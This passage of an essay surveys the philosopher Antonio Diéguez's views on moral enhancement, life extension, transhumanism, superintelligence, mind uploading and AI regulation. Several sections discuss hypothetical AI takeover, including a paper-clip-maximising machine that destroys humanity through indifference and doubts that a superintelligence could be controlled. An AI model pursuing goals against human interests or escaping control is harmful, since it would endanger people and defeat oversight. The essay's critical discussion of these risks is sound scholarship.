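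Technology cannot determine which life we should invent, though. A drug might help someone practise the violin for ten hours a day, but it would not give them a reason to play. Ortega thought that in an age of rapid technical progress, people might be able to do almost anything yet no longer know what they wanted. He called this a crisis of desires. One chapter of *Transhumanismo* is titled "Hay que saber qué desear" ("One must know what to desire").

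This is a good reply to anyone who treats greater intelligence or a longer life as an end in itself. It is less effective against someone whose life project is to become posthuman, since Ortega's account does not obviously rule that project out. It applies better to choices made for children. A child's life project is not the parents' to decide, so on Ortega's view parents who select a child's talents would do better to choose abilities that are useful in many different lives than abilities suited to one life they have picked.

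### Moral enhancement and the freedom to do wrong

Diéguez is more favourable to moral enhancement than his reputation might suggest. Savulescu and the Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson had argued that education alone may not make us good enough, soon enough, to live safely with weapons of mass destruction and environmental crises, so we should consider improving our moral dispositions by biomedical means. The British philosopher John Harris objected that people improved in this way would lose the "freedom to fall", a phrase he took from Milton, and that they would deserve no credit for doing right if they could not choose to do wrong.

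Most replies to Harris had denied that freedom requires being able to do otherwise. Diéguez, with Carissa Véliz, then at Oxford, instead argued in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* (2017) that enhancement need not reduce either our self-control or our options. The paper appeared in a 2019 issue of *Topoi*.

They start with people who are good without enhancement. A thoroughly decent person hardly considers murder, yet we do not think her less free than a murderer. They also argue that having fewer options is not always a loss. They imagine a woman with one dollar who buys the same chocolate in two shops. The second shop sells the same 99 items as the first, plus a bag of rat poison that she has no use for, and this extra option does not make her freer. A morally sensitive person may also notice options that others miss. Someone in a bitter feud may see only two ways out, leaving town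 or killing her enemy. After enhancement, she might be unable to kill but realise that she could persuade her enemy or make amends.

Harris later shifted his objection to the worry that drugs would change our attitudes without going through our reasoning. Diéguez and Véliz answer with an experiment in which researchers electrically stimulated part of the frontal cortex in 60 Dutch students and found less unconscious bias against people with Moroccan names. The stimulation gave the students no new arguments, but it seems to have increased their control over reactions they would rather not have had. Diéguez and Véliz admit that one study cannot refute Harris and use it only to show that an intervention can bypass reasoning without reducing freedom.

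Diéguez and Véliz show this, but only for people who want to change. They themselves say that imposed or manipulative enhancement could destroy autonomy. Their defence is therefore weakest for the people Persson and Savulescu have most reason to worry about, such as someone planning a biological attack, who are among the least likely to volunteer. *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion by questioning whether moral freedom is good in itself.

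### Longer lives without immortality

The transhumanist promise with the widest appeal is a longer life, and Diéguez distinguishes the evidence for it from the hype. In *¿Podremos vencer a la muerte?* (Diéguez, 2019), he reports that Juan Carlos Izpisúa's team had lengthened the lives of mice with a premature-ageing disease by 30%, and that Carlos López Otín's team had achieved about 26% in similar mice by editing genes. Some animals naturally live very long lives. Greenland sharks can live for four hundred years and bowhead whales for more than two hundred. If ageing results from mechanisms that scientists can identify, they may learn to control at least some of them.

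It does not follow that they can stop it. Mice with a disease that makes them age early are a poor guide to healthy people, and there may be undiscovered limits or side effects. According to a forecast in *The Lancet*, life expectancy was likely to rise by only 4.4 years by 2040. In 2019 Diéguez advised scepticism about even doubling the human lifespan. In the 2025 *Telos* interview he went a little further, saying that many scientists accept that people might live to 150 or more, but he still did not believe that immortality was possible.

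Much of this dispute depends on what "immortality" means. If medicine abolished ageing and each of us had a constant one-in-two-thousand chance of dying each year from accidents and other causes, we would live for two thousand years on average, but everybody would still die. Research on ageing therefore could not deliver immortality in the strict sense. Diéguez's evidence shows that nobody has good grounds to promise an indefinitely long youth, though it does not show that one is impossible. In his more careful passages, he claims only that the promise is unfounded.

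He is not persuaded by philosophers who think that death gives life its meaning. He observes that almost nobody wants to die soon, and that a person who kept feeling that way would end up wanting to live indefinitely. A few more healthy decades seem desirable to him because they would help people complete their projects. His objections to much longer lives are mostly social. Pension systems would be unsustainable, governments would have to restrict births, and one generation, physically young but increasingly cautious, might occupy the planet almost permanently.

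### When wealth becomes biology

Diéguez's main objection to enhancement is that it could turn economic inequality into biological inequality, because the first people to benefit would be those who could pay. A rich family that can now buy better schooling might in the future also buy better health or memory and, if the changes were heritable, pass them on to its descendants.

Transhumanists reply that prices fall. In his interview, Sandberg recalled that mobile phones began as toys for rich executives and later spread through poor countries, where they helped people bank and get around official control of information. He expects enhancements that come as drugs or devices to become cheap in the same way. Those that need a lot of skilled labour may stay expensive, but many countries already pay for schooling and health care from taxes and could also pay for enhancements that are important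 enough. Other defenders argue that genetic enhancement could reduce inequality by raising the abilities of the least gifted or removing inherited diseases. Diéguez accepts that prices might fall and that public health systems might step in, but he answers that an elite would already have its advantage by then.

How serious this is depends on the kind of enhancement. Someone who buys a phone ten years late loses little, because the later phone is better and cheaper. But if an enhancement works only before birth, a child whose parents could not afford it cannot get it later, when the price has fallen. Sandberg thinks such children will catch up, because drugs, implants and gene therapy will probably offer adults much the same benefits by the time the enhanced children have grown up. Yet he also suspects that many important enhancements may have to begin early, so that the growing body and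 mind can incorporate them. If he is right about that, falling prices will help the next generation more than the one that missed out.

This is a strong argument for public provision, and perhaps for delaying some enhancements until everybody can have them. It gives weaker support for refusing them altogether, and Diéguez does not use it to argue for that.

### Transhumanism as an ideology

Most of these arguments concern technologies that do not exist. In his 2020 article in *Isegoría*, Diéguez considers the effects transhumanist ideas have now. He argues that, whatever their authors intend, these ideas function as an ideology, helping to justify some of today's technological policies over others and drawing attention away from more urgent problems.

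He begins by arguing that transhumanists gain from a polarised debate. If the only alternative to their programme is a "bioconservative" refusal of all change, anyone who likes medicine will seem to be on their side. He then takes up the French philosopher Bruno Latour's charge that since the 1980s the ruling classes have given up on shared progress and sought an escape for themselves. Diéguez adds that transhumanism makes this attitude easier to accept, because transhumanists tell everyone else that they can escape too. The promise of controlling their own evolution also reassures people who feel that technology is out of control. He told Cobos (2019) more bluntly that transhumanism is a way of turning the human body into one more object of consumption.

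His most concrete example is the campaign to classify ageing as a disease. He thinks there are good philosophical reasons for doing so. The fact that ageing is natural doesn't count against this, because every disease is natural. But the classification would also make it much easier for companies to run trials of anti-ageing treatments and sell them to an enormous market. The example also shows the limits of this kind of criticism. An idea can be both reasonable and profitable, so knowing who benefits from it is a good reason to check it but doesn't settle whether it is right.

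In the last part of the article, Diéguez lists thirteen assumptions that he often finds in transhumanist writing, though he grants that few transhumanists hold them all and that some may be partly true. They include the beliefs that the biological body is a burden to discard, that the mind is information, that genes largely determine our traits, and that a goal reached without effort is worth as much as one we have struggled for. Two others seem to conflict, namely that nobody can stop these technologies and that we will be able to control their effects. In 2016 he had called this combination somewhat contradictory. A person can consistently believe both, just as someone could think that nobody could have stopped the car and still have expected seat belts. But seat belts became standard largely because governments required them, and a person who thinks regulation is futile cannot count on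 that.

Sandberg's answers help correct the list. He said that transhumanists have no common theory of what is valuable and that the movement has libertarian, social democratic and anarchist versions. When Diéguez asked whether it was conservative to adapt people to a damaged planet instead of changing how we live, Sandberg replied that most transhumanists would prefer a healthy planet, and that having a backup plan does not mean wanting to use it.

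Diéguez responds to the polarised debate by arguing that people can use technology vigorously against disease and suffering without wanting to replace the human species. He credits transhumanists with forcing an overdue discussion. He is most concerned that companies are developing a growing share of these technologies with private money, and that the public has little say over their aims.

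## Artificial intelligence, superintelligence and Silicon Valley, 2016–2026

Diéguez now worries about unaccountable companies most in the case of artificial intelligence, but in 2016 he was writing mostly about the machines. His essay *La singularidad tecnológica y el desafio posthumano* discusses the transhumanists who expect a superintelligence, a hypothetical artificial system far more capable than humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. The best known, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, predicted that a machine would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would come around 2045. Diéguez complains that people use the word "singularity" in very different senses. Here it means the predicted point at which machines improve themselves so fast that humans lose control of events.

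The idea is that a machine slightly better than its designers at designing machines could build a better one, which could build a better one still. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that the first such machine would be the last invention we need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. Diéguez calls that condition a pious wish. Kurzweil is optimistic about such machines because he expects us to merge with them.

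### From faster chips to general intelligence

Kurzweil's confidence rests partly on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years. Doubling every two years means a 32-fold increase in ten years and roughly a thousandfold increase in twenty. Diéguez objects that this is a contingent regularity, not a law of nature. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, offered it as a target for the industry, and no physical cause keeps it going. Moore himself thought the singularity would never happen. Kurzweil admits that improvement in each technology eventually levels off, but he expects a new technology to take over each time. Diéguez replies that this series must also end, and that nobody knows whether it will end before machines can take control.

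That is a good reply to Kurzweil's certainty, but neither man could tell from the early figures where growth would level off. Growth that eventually levels off looks almost exponential at first, as it does for the prey in the corrected Volterra model while they are few. Moore's law also turned out to matter less than either man assumed. Companies bought far more chips and designed chips specially for AI, and the computing power used to train the largest systems grew faster than Moore's law alone would have allowed.

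Diéguez next argued that computing power is not intelligence. A pocket calculator beats anyone at arithmetic but is useless for everything else. He thought much the same of the best AI of the time, including AlphaGo, which had just beaten human champions at the board game Go. No system had a general intelligence that it could apply to any kind of problem, and he saw no sign that one would arrive by any particular date. He added that deep learning, the method behind much of the recent progress, owed its success to faster computers and huge amounts of data rather than to any great theoretical leap.

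This was a fair description of AI in 2016, but it is out of date. A single model can now write software, translate a contract and explain a medical scan. AI also contributes to original research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system built on its general-purpose Gemini language models, had found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices (grids of numbers), including those containing complex numbers, using 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

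The remark about deep learning now counts against Diéguez. More computing power and data, along with some new network designs, took the field much further than he expected. If progress up to 2016 had needed no great theoretical leap, the next stage might not need one either.

His logical point has held up better. He granted that nobody had proved superintelligence impossible, but said this does not guarantee that we will have it, since it might be possible and still too difficult for us to build. That remains true, but it answers only people who are certain that superintelligence will come. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of it this century can accept his point and still want precautions. Some philosophers make a stronger claim. Fernando Broncano (2025), in *Las entrañas de la inteligencia artificial y lo entrañable de su uso*, concludes that the promise of the singularity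 cannot be fulfilled.

By February 2026 Diéguez was asking whether general AI was feasible, meaning a machine that *understands* the world at least as well as we do. A mathematical discovery does not settle that question, because a system might make one without understanding it in his sense. But defining general AI this way makes the question less relevant to safety, since a machine could do a great deal of harm without that kind of understanding.

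### Indifference and the case for stopping

Diéguez doubted that superintelligence would come, but he thought it could be harmful if it did. He used the familiar example of a machine whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine might use up the metal, energy and land that we need, destroying us, as he put it, through indifference rather than malevolence.

He had been reading *Superintelligence* (2014) by Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford. He found Bostrom more realistic than Kurzweil, but came away with the bleak impression that none of the proposed methods for controlling a superintelligent machine would work. He thought it futile to teach the machine ethics, because it would have no body or history like ours, no upbringing among people and perhaps no emotions. He therefore proposed that researchers build only systems for specific tasks and abandon general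 AI for ever.

Today's language models are less alien than the machine he imagined, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing and can discuss our moral rules in detail. Researchers can build on this, though a system can describe our values accurately without being guided by them.

The essay also contains a tension. Diéguez disagrees with Kurzweil and doubts that progress will go far enough for machines to acquire the will to replace us. But the paper-clip machine, his own example, has no such will and needs only a goal and enough ability to pursue it, so the danger begins earlier than he assumes in this argument.

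### Copying a mind

Kurzweil's way out for humans is mind uploading, the hypothetical copying of a person's mind into a machine. Diéguez returned to the idea in "The Singularity, Superintelligent Machines, and Mind Uploading" (2023), a chapter he wrote with his Málaga colleague Pablo García-Barranquero. They consider uploading a very remote possibility and argue that, even if it worked, it would leave a serious problem about personal identity.

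Suppose a clinic scans your brain without damaging it and runs the copy on a computer. You walk out while the program keeps running. If a bus kills you the next day, it is hard to see how you would survive just because the program still runs. If the scan had destroyed your brain, the only difference would seem to be that you died sooner. Some philosophers reply that what matters in survival is that our memories and character continue, and that they would continue in the copy. The objection does not refute them, but it should trouble anyone who pays for uploading in order not to die. In the interview with Catalán, Diéguez said that uploading was science fiction and would remain so.

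### Taking AI seriously without the singularity

Diéguez Lucena sat on the Spanish Research Ethics Committee, a national advisory body, from April 2023 to April 2025. In 2024 he published *Pensar la tecnología* ("Thinking about Technology"), a philosophical guide to current technological development. The Universidad de Málaga's *Memoria de actividades* (2024) lists an article of his from the same year whose title means "Let's take AI seriously (and leave aside the myth of the singularity)". Another, written with Iñigo de Miguel, warns that AI could make science incomprehensible by getting things right without our understanding why. Both titles point to problems that do not depend on superintelligence.

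Since September 2024, Diéguez and Manuel Arias Maldonado, a political scientist at Málaga, have led a four-year project on existential risks, technology and politics, with €55,750 from Spain's science ministry. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In his 2026 writing on the subject, Diéguez treats nuclear war and runaway climate change as more probable than an AI apocalypse.

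### The comparison with aviation

In 2025 Diéguez told Catalán that the European Union's law on AI was a model for others and that much of the criticism of it was unfair. The 2024 law bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and imposes strict duties on other uses, such as software that selects job applicants. It also obliges the makers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks. Diéguez said that a similar process in the United States had stopped after Donald Trump's election victory. He said the alternative to regulation was to let people like Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk decide how AI develops and, with it, what the economy will look like.

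Diéguez says all powerful technologies have rules, and he sees no reason to make an exception for AI. He rejects the objection that rules hold back progress, arguing that aviation has benefited from its very strict rules and that cars and medicines have benefited from theirs.

The comparison works well for the harms he mentions in the interview, such as the loss of privacy and the use of authors' work to train systems that then replace them. Lawmakers can see these harms and correct the rules. The comparison works less well for the danger he described in 2016. Flying became safe largely because investigators studied each crash and changed the rules, but after a catastrophe with a superintelligence there might be nobody left to investigate. Regulators would need convincing evidence of safety before anyone built the system, and nobody yet knows how to provide it.

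### The apocalypse as a sales pitch

Since then his criticism has become more political. In *El apocalipsis*, an essay for the February 2026 issue of the magazine *Letras Libres*, Diéguez tries to explain why some of the people building AI talk so much about the end of the world. He says they argue that an uncontrolled superintelligence could kill everybody, while one aligned with our interests would save us, so it matters enormously who builds it. In his account, they add that only they know how to build it properly, so governments should leave them alone. He calls this a favourite story of technology magnates who reject any regulation of AI. He thinks it serves as an ideology, much as he had said of transhumanism, by justifying more money for AI research at the expense of other things.

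Diéguez describes a party at a San Francisco mansion in 2025 where the guests discussed what should come after humanity. One philosopher there proposed a superintelligence that could learn goodness for itself, so that we would at least leave a worthy heir. Diéguez asks why it should matter to us whether whatever exists after us shares our idea of the good. One answer is that many people care about what happens after their death, but that is hardly a reason to hasten our replacement.

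Diéguez is harder on Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir. Thiel fears an Antichrist who will win power by talking about Armageddon and offering peace and safety, perhaps through a world government that controls technology. Diéguez points out that Thiel himself talks a lot about Armageddon, and that although Thiel is a libertarian who wants to escape politics, he depends on enormous government contracts.

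Diéguez ends by asking Gemini, Google's AI, whether the executives are sincere. It replied that many may really be terrified, but that the same rhetoric is also a powerful marketing tool. Diéguez thinks this is a good answer and says he also suspects a marketing strategy. The reply is weak evidence, since a chatbot may only repeat what many people have already written, but his conclusion does not depend on it. He takes the idea that we must contain Silicon Valley from the American AI researcher Gary Marcus, and adds that this is both more urgent and easier than containing AI.

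In September he returned to the theme in the same magazine with *Contener a Silicon Valley y otros empeños difíciles* ("Containing Silicon Valley and Other Difficult Undertakings", 2026), a less optimistic title than the February essay would suggest. The thesis is starker in the summary printed with it: the real danger is the elite that controls AI, rather than AI itself, and this elite stirs up fear of the apocalypse so that it can act without regulation.

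Between 2016 and 2026, Diéguez's main concern shifted from the machine, which he thought should never be built, to the people building it, whom he wanted to bring under democratic control. This was a change of emphasis, since even in 2016 he had described Singularity University, which promoted Kurzweil's ideas, as much more of a marketing business than a university.

Others writing in Spanish have made similar arguments. In *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA*, Carlos del Castillo (2026) interviewed a philosopher on a United Nations panel who wants us to take back control from the "tech bros", not from AI. Carlos López Blanco (2026) argues in *La inteligencia artificial* that regulation should target people, not algorithms. In *Ni destructora ni salvadora, lo que hay en medio del mito*, the digital-rights organisation Derechos Digitales says that the story of an all-powerful machine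 inflates investors' expectations and helps companies avoid responsibility.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The marketing explanation is plausible for an executive seeking investors, but it does not explain the warnings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two American researchers whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in 2025. They are selling a book rather than an AI system, and the leading companies would have to give up their main project if governments took their advice. Diéguez mentions the book and describes Yudkowsky as one of the harshest critics of how AI is being developed, but does not discuss his reasons.

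Some AI engineers have also resigned and warned of the end of humanity. Félix Hernández (2026), in *Del apocalipsis ferroviario al de la Inteligencia Artificial*, compares them with the nineteenth-century doctors who panicked about trains. The engineers may be just as wrong, but their resignations make it less likely that they meant their warnings as advertising for their companies.

Diéguez is another counterexample. In 2016 he was a philosophy professor with no AI to sell, and he called general AI the most threatening project in the field and wanted to abandon it for ever. He also thought it unsurprising that many leading scientists had signed an open letter which, as he described it, called for stricter control of AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares now want something close to what he wanted for general AI, so their warning deserves an answer on its merits if his did.

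Spreading fear is also a risky way to avoid regulation, because people who believe the companies' warnings are likely to demand more of it. Roger Senserrich (2026), in *El robot del fin del mundo*, imagines a company that offers a city almost free energy from a new reactor, with a 10% chance that it will explode within a decade and vaporise everything within 50 kilometres. Nearly all the voters would be horrified. Senserrich thinks the leading AI companies are openly making us this kind of offer. Adrián Vázquez (2026), in *Alarma global por el avance sin freno de la IA*, reported the technology elite's warnings in the same month as efforts by a coalition of countries and organisations to regulate AI.

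Not all the companies reject regulation, either. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom signed later that month. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who report risks. It is weaker than SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed a year earlier and which would have forbidden developers to release a model with an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe.

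Diéguez's claim is therefore too broad if he means the whole industry. The narrower claim that companies prefer rules that leave most decisions to them fits SB 53 quite well. But Anthropic had also told Newsom that the benefits of the amended SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs.

His contrast between containing Silicon Valley and containing AI is less sharp than it sounds. As long as people still control AI, governments can contain it only by restricting those who build and use it. His 2016 proposal to give up general AI would have restricted Silicon Valley more than anything in the European law. Companies outside Silicon Valley also build these systems. American rules would not bind Chinese companies, so the problem of rivalry that Moravec raised in the 1980s remains.

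### When good advice destroys knowledge

In August 2026, between the two *Letras Libres* essays, Diéguez wrote about a different danger in *¿Transformará la IA en el futuro la mente humana?*, published by the magazine *Jot Down*. It begins with a mathematical model by the economist Daron Acemoglu and his colleagues Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar. The model concerns AI agents, systems that act for us as well as informing us, and leads to what they call "knowledge collapse".

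When people solve a particular problem, they often learn something general that others can use. A farmer who works out why one field keeps flooding learns about drainage, and so do the neighbours. If an AI agent gives every farmer exact instructions for every field, harvests improve, but farmers have little reason to study drainage, and the shared stock of knowledge shrinks. In time the AI also gets worse, because it needs fresh data from humans to stay accurate. In the most extreme case, all human knowledge eventually disappears.

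Diéguez calls the idea disturbing. The conclusions of such a model depend on its assumptions, and one of these seems to be that general knowledge has to come from people. AI systems that make mathematical discoveries make that assumption less certain. The worry remains, because a library of correct results that nobody understands would be a poor substitute for human knowledge. Diéguez had written about that possibility in 2024.

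The model also does not fit well with the claim, made a month later, that the real danger is the elite. In the model, the knowledge disappears even though nobody behaves badly and each person sensibly accepts good advice. Replacing the executives with better people would not prevent this, though rules about how we use AI, in schools for example, might help.
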